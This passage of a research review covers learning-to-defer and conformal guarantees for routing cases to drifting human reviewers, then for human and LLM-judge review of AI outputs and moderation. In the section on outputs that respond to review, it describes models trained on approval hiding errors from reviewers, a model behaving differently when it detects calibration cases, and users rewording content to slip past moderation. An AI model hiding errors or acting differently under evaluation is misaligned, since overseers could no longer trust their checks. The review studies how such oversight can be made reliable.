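Audits show how accurate reviewers were on past cases, and it can take many audits to detect a change. Several recent systems instead use the time of day, recent results or workload to predict how accurate a reviewer is now, and route cases accordingly. Good predictions can raise accuracy, but they don't guarantee an error rate. A system may estimate that a reviewer has an 80% chance of being right when the true figure is 60%.

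### The optimal rule when accuracy changes

Mou and colleagues make the optimal deferral rule depend on time. The system defers case x at time t when the reviewer's chance of being right at that time, P_t(m = y | x), is at least the probability of the most likely answer. That probability doesn't change over time.

With one reviewer, tracking helps only if the reviewer's accuracy is sometimes above the model's and sometimes below it. Suppose a doctor is right on 90% of a certain kind of lesion in the morning and 70% in the afternoon. If the model is right on 80% of them, the system should defer to the doctor in the morning and keep the cases in the afternoon. If the model is right on 60%, the system should defer all day, and if it is right on 95%, the system should keep the cases all day.

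Mou and colleagues train the rejector in two ways. The per-step version has a separate deferral output for each position in a session, so it learns how accurate the reviewer usually is at that point. The recurrent version uses a network with memory, which also receives the result of the reviewer's last checked answer. It gets a result after every case in training, but in use it gets results only from deferred cases and reuses the latest one until another arrives. Both versions have consistency proofs, but neither has a limit on its error rate.

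### Results with simulated drift

Training requires the reviewer's answer to every training case, so Mou and colleagues simulated the reviewers. For CIFAR-10, they copied the accuracy curves of three CIFAR10-H annotators whose accuracy had dropped during their sessions. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system.

| Reviewer's drift | Ordinary deferral | Per-step | Recurrent | Recurrent, no results in use |
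|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden collapse (annotator 454) | 90.38% | 93.83% | 93.70% | 93.34% |
| Brief lapse (annotator 1004) | 91.51% | 93.52% | 93.66% | 93.62% |
| Late decline (annotator 54) | 93.93% | 94.86% | 94.84% | 94.80% |

Withholding the reviewer's results reduces the gain by at most 0.36 points, with a standard error of 0.21. Nearly all the gain therefore comes from advance information about when the reviewer will get worse. The performance of simulated annotator 454 collapses at the same point in every session, which would not happen with a real reviewer.

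A further test added a 15-point drop in the reviewer's accuracy that lasted five photographs and was absent from training. During the drop, the recurrent version's lead over ordinary deferral shrank from 3.3 to 2.4 points for annotator 454, from 2.2 to 0.7 for annotator 1004 and from 0.9 to 0.2 for annotator 54. Recent results mattered more here, contributing 0.2 to 0.6 points. In another test, sessions ran ten photographs longer than in training. When annotator 54 was also 10 points less accurate than at the end of the training curve, the recurrent version did 1.6 points worse than ordinary deferral.

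Mou and colleagues also replayed the annotators' real answers. The recurrent version raised accuracy from 87.7% to 91.5% for annotator 454, from 89.0% to 90.8% for annotator 1004 and from 95.3% to 96.1% for annotator 54, though the last gain could be chance. The replay shows that the method still works when some photographs are harder than others. But each annotator gave only 200 answers, and the training curves came from those same answers, so the replay doesn't show that an annotator's next session would follow the same curve.

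The medical test used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. Mou and colleagues gave the reviewer's drift the same shape as in the Basel data on edited reports, scaled to the accuracy of real radiologists, 69.5% to 88.5%. They found this drift too small to change the deferral decisions, so they doubled the differences between weekdays and multiplied the swings within each day by six, which widened the accuracy range to 50% to 100%. In this stress test, as they call it, using one recurrent model per weekday raised the area under the curve, averaged over 14 findings, from 0.792 to 0.836. With the smaller drift, tracking the reviewer's condition would presumably have helped little.

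For hate speech, they invented three curves for how a reviewer's performance changes over ten posts. The recurrent version raised accuracy from 90.7% to 92.1% when the reviewer declined steadily, from 91.1% to 92.5% when the reviewer warmed up and then tired, and from 93.0% to 93.9% when the reviewer improved with practice.

### Learning from one answer at a time

A hospital rarely has complete records of each reviewer at every hour. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* describes a system that learns while in use, as reviewers come and go and their accuracy changes. For each case:

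1. The system scores every diagnosis and every available reviewer, using one set of weights for each.
2. It usually takes the option with the highest score, but sometimes picks one at random. The chance of a random pick starts at 50% and falls to 10% by the 1,000th case.
3. It learns only whether the chosen diagnosis or reviewer was right.
4. It adjusts the weights, dividing the result by the probability of the choice so that rare choices count for more.

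The system's random picks include diagnoses as well as reviewers. With seven diagnoses and ten reviewers, it would pick at random on about 690 of the first 10,000 cases. In about 290 of those cases, it would issue a random diagnosis without asking anyone. A hospital would have to restrict the random picks to reviewers, and the proof doesn't cover that restriction.

The guarantee limits regret, which is the system's total expected loss minus that of the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. Over T cases, regret grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3), so the limit on average regret per case halves when the number of cases grows eightfold. This limit is very loose at first. With seven diagnoses, ten reviewers, the paper's suggested cap on the weights and any unstated constant set to 1, it falls below one error per case only after about 1.7 billion cases.

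The proof also makes two assumptions that matter for drift:

- *One fixed rule must be the best on every case.* Reviewers may drift only in ways that the case's features describe. If the features include the hour, a fixed rule can allow for a reviewer who fades in the afternoon, but it can't allow for a sudden lapse that no feature signals.
- *Nature fixes the reviewers' accuracy in advance.* It may change over time, but not in response to the system's random choices, so a reviewer can't tire because the system asked them.

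The paper also proves a faster rate, √T, if one option has at least 1 − 1/√T of the total score on every case. This rate applies only when the system should never defer. The diagnoses' scores here are their probabilities, which add up to 1. A reviewer's score is one minus the expected cost of asking them, so the score is at most 1. A reviewer can therefore never have more than half the total, but the theorem requires at least three quarters. The paper calls the condition a theoretical low-noise regime and doesn't claim that its experiments meet it.

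In the main experiment, three simulated reviewers sorted 100,000 news articles into four classes. Each was reliable on two classes at first and gradually became reliable on the other two instead. The system's accuracy rose over the run, and it mostly chose reviewers who were right. However, it used a different update from the one in the proof. Another test used human labels for photographs with added noise, and the reviewers' skills stayed fixed. The system was right 65.2% of the time, compared with 61.5% for a rule that asked a random reviewer whenever the network's confidence was below 50%. But the system deferred 95% of the photographs, while the simpler rule deferred 55%.

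One reviewer's answer can also provide information about the others. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates variation that experts share from variation specific to each one. If two experts' deviations have a correlation of 0.6, observing one removes 36% of the variance in the prediction for the other. Other reviewers' answers could therefore reveal fatigue across a whole department, but not one person's lapse. The experts in that work are forecasting models, and the regret guarantee requires an accurate model of how they vary together.

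### Fatigue caused by routing

The systems so far treat drift as something that happens to reviewers whatever the system does. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, make a reviewer's accuracy depend on n, the number of cases the system has already sent them that session:

- up to a peak at n_peak cases, accuracy is w_start + (w_peak − w_start)(n/n_peak)²
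- after that, it is w_base + (w_peak − w_base)/(1 + exp(k(n − n_mid))).

In one of their examples, scaled to a session of 200 cases, the reviewer starts at 90%, peaks at 100% after ten cases, then falls to 85% after 75 and 72% after 100. Cases the AI handles cause no fatigue. The reviewer recovers overnight but not during a session.

This breaks the optimal deferral rule's assumption that a decision about one case doesn't constrain the next. Suppose a reviewer is right 90% of the time on the first case they see and 60% on the second. The model has an 80% chance of being right on the first case to arrive and a 40% chance on the next. A system that compares these chances case by case defers both, and the expected number of correct decisions is 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5. If the model decides the first case and the reviewer sees only the second, the expected number is 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7.

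Zhang and colleagues therefore train the rejector by reinforcement learning over simulated sessions. It takes each case and the reviewer's workload as input and receives a point for every correct decision. A penalty grows whenever the share of deferred cases leaves a chosen range, such as 55% to 65%.

They compared methods by accuracy averaged over all possible shares of deferred cases. On CIFAR-100, their system scored 74.0%, and the best of four earlier methods scored 71.0%. On three other image collections, their system led by 0.9 to 1.5 points. As expected, the lead on CIFAR-100 was smaller when the reviewer's accuracy stayed high (0.8 points) than when it fell quickly from fatigue (5.0 points). Giving an ordinary deferral system a memory, without reinforcement learning, improved accuracy when the system deferred few cases but reduced it when the system deferred many.

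The reviewers were again simulated, and every case tired them by the same amount. One test applied a real fatigue curve to simulated answers about tissue slides. The curve came from a study in which mammogram readers' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. The model would not fit the English mammography readers, who became more accurate during a session and lost part of that gain after short breaks.

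### Regret, accuracy and coverage

Both Mou and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use "coverage" for the share of cases that the AI decides alone. Coverage in that sense does not measure whether a set contains the right reviewers.

The earlier example with reviewers A and B shows that regret, accuracy and the miss rate need not change together. The system always asks A, who remains the more accurate of the two, so its regret compared with always asking the best reviewer stays at zero. If both reviewers tire, the miss rate falls to 4.7%, but only 60% of decisions are right. If only B improves, 90% of decisions are right, but the miss rate rises to 27.5%.

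Regret compares a system with the best permitted rule, so it can be low even when all the reviewers are exhausted. Measured accuracy describes the reviewers and cases in the test. A limit on the miss rate is an absolute guarantee, but it covers only which reviewers are in the set.

A proof of low regret, limited coverage error or accurate probability estimates doesn't establish the other two. In Skalse and colleagues' comparison of online conformal methods, some methods have a proof of low regret, some have a proven limit on coverage error after a given number of cases, and some have both. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) presents a method that learns a language model's accuracy from delayed human feedback, and evaluates it by regret, not by how well its probability estimates match reality.

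Tracking a reviewer's condition can't turn a long-run coverage guarantee into one for the next case. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) points out that an unexpected change can make the next prediction set miss the true value with probability close to one. Its guarantees apply to average coverage, either since monitoring began or over a recent window.

### Tracked estimates as scores for reviewer sets

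A tracked estimate could still be useful as the score s_j in a reviewer set. Mou and colleagues' deferral output can be converted to the reviewer's current chance of being right in the same way as an ordinary softmax share. They suggest handling several reviewers by giving each a separate memory, but their experiments use only one reviewer at a time.

More accurate scores would make the sets smaller. Suppose A is right 90% of the time in the morning and 10% in the afternoon, B is the reverse, and half the cases arrive in each period. A network that ignores the time gives both a score of 50%, so the system has to ask both on every case to keep the miss rate below 10%. If the network tracks each reviewer's condition, its scores are 90% and 10%, and the system can halve the number of reviews by asking only the reviewer who is currently better, at a miss rate of 5.5%.

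The threshold still has to come from calibration, and the scores must be produced the same way in calibration and in use. This is easy to get wrong because the tracker could receive every reviewer's latest result during calibration, when all of them answer every case, but in use it receives results only from those the system asked. If missing results led it to rank A and B in the wrong order on 10% of cases, the miss rate would be 85.5% on those cases and 13.5% overall. A hospital could avoid this by using only information that doesn't depend on whom the system asked, such as the hour or the results of random audits.

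Cases from the same day are also not exchangeable when reviewers tire, but whole days may be. A hospital could freeze a tracker that resets every morning, then ask all ten reviewers about one randomly chosen deferred case on each of 99 days. If the days are exchangeable, these cases are exchangeable with a randomly chosen deferred case from a new day, and the usual guarantee holds on average over that day's deferred cases. This takes 990 answers, as before, but spreads them over about five months of working days. A trend over those months would void the guarantee.

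Workload is harder to deal with because the threshold affects how tired reviewers become. The system tires the people it asks and leaves the others fresh, which creates the uneven drift that can raise the miss rate. In the example, the rate rises from 5.5% to 7.0% if only A gets worse. Calibrating in one long batch could add to the problem, because B would be tired by the end of the batch but fresh in daily use, and so would be right more often than in the calibration records. The adaptive update's long-run limit still holds, because it covers changes that respond to the threshold, but it requires a continuing supply of cases that every reviewer answers.

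Nobody appears to have tested conformal reviewer sets on drifting reviewers, at least in papers since 2025. Zhao and colleagues' robot method comes close because it allows for changes in a human supervisor's behaviour, but it predicts the supervisor's actions and doesn't choose among reviewers. Gollapudi and colleagues test their selection method under a shift designed to defeat it, but the method chooses among label sets rather than reviewers. CIFAR10-H could support a first test because it records the order in which each person worked and has about 51 labels for each photograph. Researchers could calculate how many of the annotators who labelled a photograph correctly were left out of a set. But the annotators saw each photograph at different points in their sessions, so the data can't show how a whole team tires together.

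## Whether the guarantees apply to human review of AI outputs

A company that has people check an AI model's answers, code or planned actions faces much the same problem as the hospital. It has more outputs than its reviewers can read, and each reviewer is better at some kinds than others. The argument for using reviewer sets here has four premises:

1. The calibration cases resemble the cases that will arrive later.
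2. Someone can establish which reviewers were right.
3. The cases do not respond to the reviewers.
4. At least one reviewer in the pool can judge each case.

Most published guarantees for human review of AI outputs concern whether to accept an automated verdict or pass the case to people, a decision that comes before choosing reviewers. They rely on assumptions similar to those behind reviewer sets, so tests of these guarantees are the best available evidence of how a reviewer set would perform.

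### Guarantees for escalating AI judgements

Language models now often judge the outputs of other models. Jung, Brahman and Choi (*Trust or Escalate*, 2024) have such a judge pick the better of two answers, and accept its choice only if its confidence reaches a threshold. They measure confidence by prompting the judge several times with different examples of human preferences and averaging the results. If a cheap judge's confidence is too low, the pair goes to a stronger one, and if the strongest judge's confidence is also too low, the system abstains.

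The method sets its thresholds using about 500 calibration pairs with known human preferences. It starts with the strictest threshold and loosens it step by step. At each step it computes an upper confidence limit on how often people disagree with the accepted choices, and it stops before that limit exceeds the allowed rate. At least 90% of calibration sets then give thresholds that keep disagreement within that rate, which is a stronger guarantee than one that holds only on average over calibration sets. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations with competing answers, the target was 85% agreement with people. The system accepted 63% of pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits. When GPT-4 judged every pair, it agreed with people about 78% of the time.

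*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a less cautious rule, which accepts more verdicts. At a 10% target, at most nine of 100 accepted calibration verdicts may be wrong. On three collections of human preferences, the error rate among accepted verdicts averaged 9.7% to 9.9%.

Exchangeability alone does not always keep this rate at or below 10%, contrary to their theorem. Suppose a judge is wrong 20% of the time, however confident it is. Its ten most confident calibration verdicts will all be right by luck about 11% of the time, and ten correct verdicts are enough for the rule to start accepting new ones, 20% of which will be wrong. The proof treats the new case as if it had helped to set the threshold. Ordinary conformal risk control avoids this problem because its loss never rises as the set grows, whereas accepting more verdicts can raise or lower this loss.

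Two further methods limit different quantities:

- Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, check factual answers. An unsure judge searches the web, and abstains if it is still unsure. The error rate among accepted verdicts stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of judge, model and dataset. A footnote explains that the "human review" of the remaining cases was not implemented, so the guarantee covers only what the AI keeps.
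- Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, use a panel of AI judges, which they tested on 1,800 pairs of replies with human labels. They limit the share of all cases on which the panel accepts a wrong verdict, and abstentions count as correct. As with one-label sets, the error rate among the accepted verdicts can therefore be well above the limit.

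The cases left for people tend to be the hard ones. In Jung and colleagues' study, an average of 90% of annotators agreed with the majority on pairs the system accepted, compared with 82% on pairs where it abstained. If a system accepts 60% of cases with a 10% error rate, and people are wrong on 20% of the rest, the overall error rate is 14%. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) provides a guarantee for the whole delegation rule, including escalation. An organization can use a pilot with a finite number of expert evaluations to establish, before deployment, that the rule meets its experts' own quality standard.

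### New models and new tasks

Companies often replace their models and put them to new uses, so old calibration cases may not resemble new ones. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) tested this for 90% intervals around model ratings estimated by AI judges. The table compares its results with those of three other papers that kept an old threshold after a change.

| What changed | Target | Result with the old threshold |
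|---|---|---|
| From an easy benchmark to harder ones (Badshah and colleagues, *SCOPE*) | At most 10% error | 15% to 20% |
| From harder benchmarks to the easy one (same paper) | At most 10% error | 3.5% to 6.7% |
| Outputs from other models (Jung and colleagues) | 85% agreement in at least 90% of runs | Met in 91% of runs |
| Web search results three months later (Badshah and colleagues, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*) | At most 10% error | 9% and 3% on two datasets |
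| New collections of conversations (*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*) | 90% coverage | 71% and 82% |

The two reassuring results come from tests with mild changes. Jung and colleagues divided the models at random, so those in the test were no newer or stronger on average than those used for calibration. In the web search test, the questions, answers and judge stayed the same. A new release is more like a move to another benchmark, and nobody knows beforehand whether its errors will be easier or harder to catch.

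Even a fixed judge can be good at checking one model and poor at checking another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) scores judges by the share of right answers they pass plus the share of wrong answers they catch, minus one, so that guessing scores zero. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on another's. Calibrating the judge on one model's answers and reusing that calibration for the other can reverse a comparison between the two models.

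The judge may change too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. One new version was more lenient than its predecessor, and another gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. According to Zhang and Yang, recalibration can correct a judge that has become uniformly harsher or more lenient, but not one that ranks cases differently or has stopped distinguishing between them. An audit of about 200 calls to the judge can show which of these changes has happened. Recalibrating a conformal threshold restores its guarantee after any of them, because the guarantee holds for any scoring method. But if the scores are nearly identical, the system has to accept almost everything or almost nothing.

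A method that held up better under shift could make recalibration unnecessary. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combined several signs of uncertainty and tested the result on language models that choose from a list of options. Under ten kinds of shift, the error rate among accepted answers exceeded the 10% target in three to five of 27 tests, compared with nine to 14 for conformal sets. The comparison is somewhat unfair to conformal sets, which guarantee coverage and not the error rate among accepted answers. Saeed and colleagues say that no guarantee is possible for shifts the system has never seen.

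The best reply is to recalibrate for every release. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, fresh human labels raised coverage from 71% on one collection and 82% on the other to about 94% on both. The time needed depends mainly on how long each review takes. At one minute each, the 990 answers needed to calibrate a set for ten reviewers take 16.5 hours. At half an hour each, which is plausible for a long report or a large change to a program, they take 495 hours, or more than six working days for each reviewer. The company would have to repeat this for every release and for each kind of task that needs its own guarantee. Until recalibration is finished, it must either delay the new model or use it with a threshold that no longer carries a guarantee.

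Deciding only whether to accept an AI verdict takes much less labelling. In the *SCOPE* experiments, the system accepted nearly as many verdicts with 200 labelled cases as with 1,000. Labelling 200 cases would take 100 hours at half an hour each, if one person's label is enough for each case.

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) presents a method that does not require past cases to resemble future ones. It needs a complete batch of items, so it suits a backlog of documents but not an agent waiting for permission to act. With high probability, the method keeps the share of wrong labels in the batch below a chosen level. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes it as using a small number of expert labels to set a threshold on the AI's uncertainty. Experts then label every item above the threshold, and the AI labels the rest.

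### Agreement and truth

A biopsy can show whether a lesion was a melanoma, but often no such test exists for a legal analysis or a research plan. The company may then have to treat a panel's majority view as the correct answer, in which case its guarantee covers only agreement with the panel.

Suppose each output is either acceptable or not, the panel's majority is right on 80% of outputs, and a judge agrees with the majority on 90% of them. The judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 70%, if it disagrees with the majority only when the majority is right, to 90%, if it disagrees only when the majority is wrong.

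Reviewer sets have a worse problem, because the panel is made up of the people the system chooses among. If one security specialist finds a flaw that nine colleagues miss, the majority verdict is that the code is safe. In the calibration record, the nine then count as right and the specialist as wrong. A set that leaves out the specialist has a loss of zero, and a network trained on such records learns to give the specialist low scores on the cases where the company most needs that person's review.

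The test of wrong labels in the *SCOPE* paper doesn't settle this question, because it covers only random mistakes. When Badshah and colleagues reversed 5% to 20% of the calibration labels at random, the error rate stayed below 10% because the threshold became stricter. With a tenth of the labels reversed, one judge accepted 2% of cases instead of 55%. Random mistakes have this effect because they look like disagreement between the judge and the panel. If the judge and the panel make the same mistake, it looks like agreement and the threshold becomes less strict.

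For some tasks, agreement may be what the company wants. If people are choosing the more pleasant of two replies, or applying a content rule that a committee wrote and interprets, there may be no correct answer beyond their considered judgement. Other tasks have checks that don't depend on the reviewers, such as running a program or comparing an answer with a reference. But these checks can still rely on another fallible judge. In its main experiments, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* used a small language model to decide whether answers matched the reference.

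Where neither reply works, a company can still spend far more on its calibration cases than on ordinary ones. It could send a few hundred outputs to outside specialists and give them several days for each. The guarantee would then cover agreement with a much better standard, but the answers would arrive late, when a newer model might already be in use.

### Outputs that respond to review

Training a model on human approval can make its remaining errors harder for people to spot. If such training continues after calibration, reviewers may miss a larger share of the errors in new outputs than they did during calibration. Badshah and colleagues list "strategic model behaviors" among the things that could weaken their guarantee.

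A company can avoid much of this by finishing training, freezing the model and calibrating on outputs from that final version. The difficulty is then having to recalibrate for each release, as long as nobody uses the reviewers' later answers to train the deployed model. But freezing doesn't stop users from adapting. People who want to get forbidden content past a moderation system can try many wordings and keep those that work. Freezing also doesn't help if the model can tell calibration cases from real ones and behaves differently on them.

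The adaptive update keeps its long-run limit on errors even if the cases change in response to the reviewers. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on a related method, conformal decision theory, which controls long-run risk without assumptions about how the cases arise. Neither method helps with errors that nobody notices, because the threshold moves the wrong way when a harmful output is recorded as acceptable.

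### Cases nobody can judge

The miss rate counts a case as a success when no reviewer is right, so it can also fall when AI outputs become too difficult for anyone in the pool to review correctly.

Suppose that no reviewer can correctly judge 10% of the outputs, and that the set misses the correct reviewer for 15% of the rest. Outputs that nobody can judge don't count as misses, so the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 15%, or 13.5%, which exceeds a 10% limit. Now suppose that a more capable model replaces the old one, and no reviewer can correctly judge half of its outputs. If nothing else changes, the miss rate falls to 7.5%, and the system meets the limit because reviewers can judge fewer of the outputs.

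This calculation assumes that the reviewers are all wrong together, as they might be about a convincing but false argument. If they are instead guessing between "approve" and "reject", about five of every ten will be right on a typical output. A set that always leaves out two of the ten misses about 20% of the correct reviewers, so a set must include at least nine to miss no more than about 10%. Very large sets can therefore be a sign that nobody knows the answer, and a majority vote of those nine reviewers would still be right only half the time.

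Companies can make lucky guesses rarer by counting a reviewer as right about a faulty program only if the reviewer finds the fault, rather than just rejecting the program. They can also report, alongside the miss rate, how often no reviewer was right. Both remedies require an independent way to establish the truth, such as planted faults.

Another option is to send more cases to people whenever the automated part is unreliable. The method in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) sends every item to a person if no design with fewer human reviews meets its error limits. This is a sensible default when people are better judges than the AI, but extra reviews don't help with a case that nobody in the pool can judge. The system should then report that nobody can tell, and the company needs its own rule for what happens next, such as blocking the action, because conformal guarantees don't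 provide one.

### Content moderation and rare, severe decisions

The guarantees' assumptions are easiest to meet when cases are numerous, short and similar. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, describes human review on that scale. If a moderation service handles 100,000 posts a day and each review takes a minute, it can collect 1,000 new calibration cases daily and set separate thresholds for spam, insults and threats. Most mistakes are about equally serious, and the service can reverse many of them on appeal, so an average error rate is a reasonable summary of performance. Reviewers may still become quicker to approve posts or lose skill from relying on the AI, but random audits can reveal this within days.

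Decisions about possible violence are different. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, the company gave no baseline for that number. The number also doesn't cover dangerous conversations that led to no referral. *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that British Columbia is suing OpenAI over one such alleged case. The province alleges that the company flagged ChatGPT conversations linked to a deadly school shooting but failed to warn the police.

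Such failures barely change the average miss rate. If 20 of 100,000 flagged conversations involve a real threat, a system that leaves out every correct reviewer on all 20 adds only 0.02 percentage points to its miss rate. Setting a separate threshold for severe cases would require at least nine of them for a 10% error rate, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

A company that wants high confidence in its own error rate needs even more cases. By the exact binomial formula that Badshah and colleagues use for AI verdicts, a company that finds no mistakes in 20 severe cases can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that its error rate is below 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 cases without a mistake, and 0.1% takes 2,995. At 200 severe cases a quarter, collecting 2,995 would take nearly four years, and the model would have changed many times by then.

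Assigning a higher loss to severe mistakes doesn't reduce the number of cases required. Suppose one case in 5,000 is severe and missing it counts as a loss of 1,000. To miss at most a tenth of the severe cases, the system must keep its average loss at or below 0.02. Conformal risk control then needs at least 49,999 calibration cases, even if the loss is zero on all of them. About ten of those would be severe, which is roughly the number needed to set a separate threshold for severe cases.

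For severe decisions, it may be better to ask every reviewer than to select some. Asking all ten members of a pool about 200 possible referrals a quarter takes 2,000 reviews, and the miss rate is zero without calibration. The system still has to recognize those 200 among far more conversations, which is an ordinary high-volume problem with very few examples of the kind it needs to find. If British Columbia's allegation is correct, the company had already found the conversations, and the failure lay in what it decided to do about them, which a reviewer set does not control.
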